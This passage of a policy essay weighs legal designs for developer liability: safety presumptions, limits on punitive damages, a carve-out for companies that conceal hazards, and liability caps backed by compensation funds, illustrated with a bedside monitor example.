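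A rebuttable presumption that a compliant product is safe, like Florida's, gives companies some predictability, but its effect depends on how hard it is to rebut. If the presumption defeated more than 60 per cent of valid claims in this example, the developer's expected liability would fall below $2 million and the developer would stop taking the precaution. Victims of a specification gap would also need access to the company's test records, which may be the only proof that the test left them out.

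Shielding compliant developers from punitive damages would still let victims recover compensation. New Jersey and Ohio already limit punitive damages for many FDA-approved drugs. In *Benavides*, a similar rule would have removed most of the award against Tesla but none of the compensation. The main drawback is that punitive damages can make up for claims that nobody brings. If a developer caused $5 million in harm but victims had only a one-in-four chance of succeeding, its expected liability would be $1.25 million, too little to justify a precaution that costs more. A court would have to multiply the damages by four to restore the incentive. Because concealment makes claims less likely, lawmakers could leave punitive damages available against companies that conceal harm.

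If a company loses the shield when it hides what it knows, the developer in the example can either report the hazard, which lets the regulator require the precaution, or stay silent and risk paying for all the harm. But a company might respond by not looking for hazards, so it should also lose the shield for hazards that a reasonable search would have found. Someone other than the regulator must also be able to decide whether the company hid something, because an agency may be reluctant to announce that a company deceived it. Michigan's exception failed largely because patients had to wait for the FDA to make that finding.

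A cap on liability, combined with a compensation fund, suits harms that could bankrupt a company. The United States has used this arrangement for nuclear power since 1957. Plant operators must buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and together these cover about $16 billion. In the example, any cap below $40 million would make it cheaper for the developer to skip the precaution. A flat charge on every developer, like the tax on vaccines, costs a careful company as much as a careless one. A charge that rises with a company's record of incidents would reward care, but it would also give companies a reason to hide incidents, so the fund would need its own investigators.

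These designs can be combined. For the bedside monitor, a reasonable combination would give the company a presumption only for risks the FDA had examined, remove it if the company hid what it knew, and require insurance to pay the family. The company could then rely on the FDA's decision about how accurate the monitor had to be for the patients in the test, but not against a patient whom the test had excluded.
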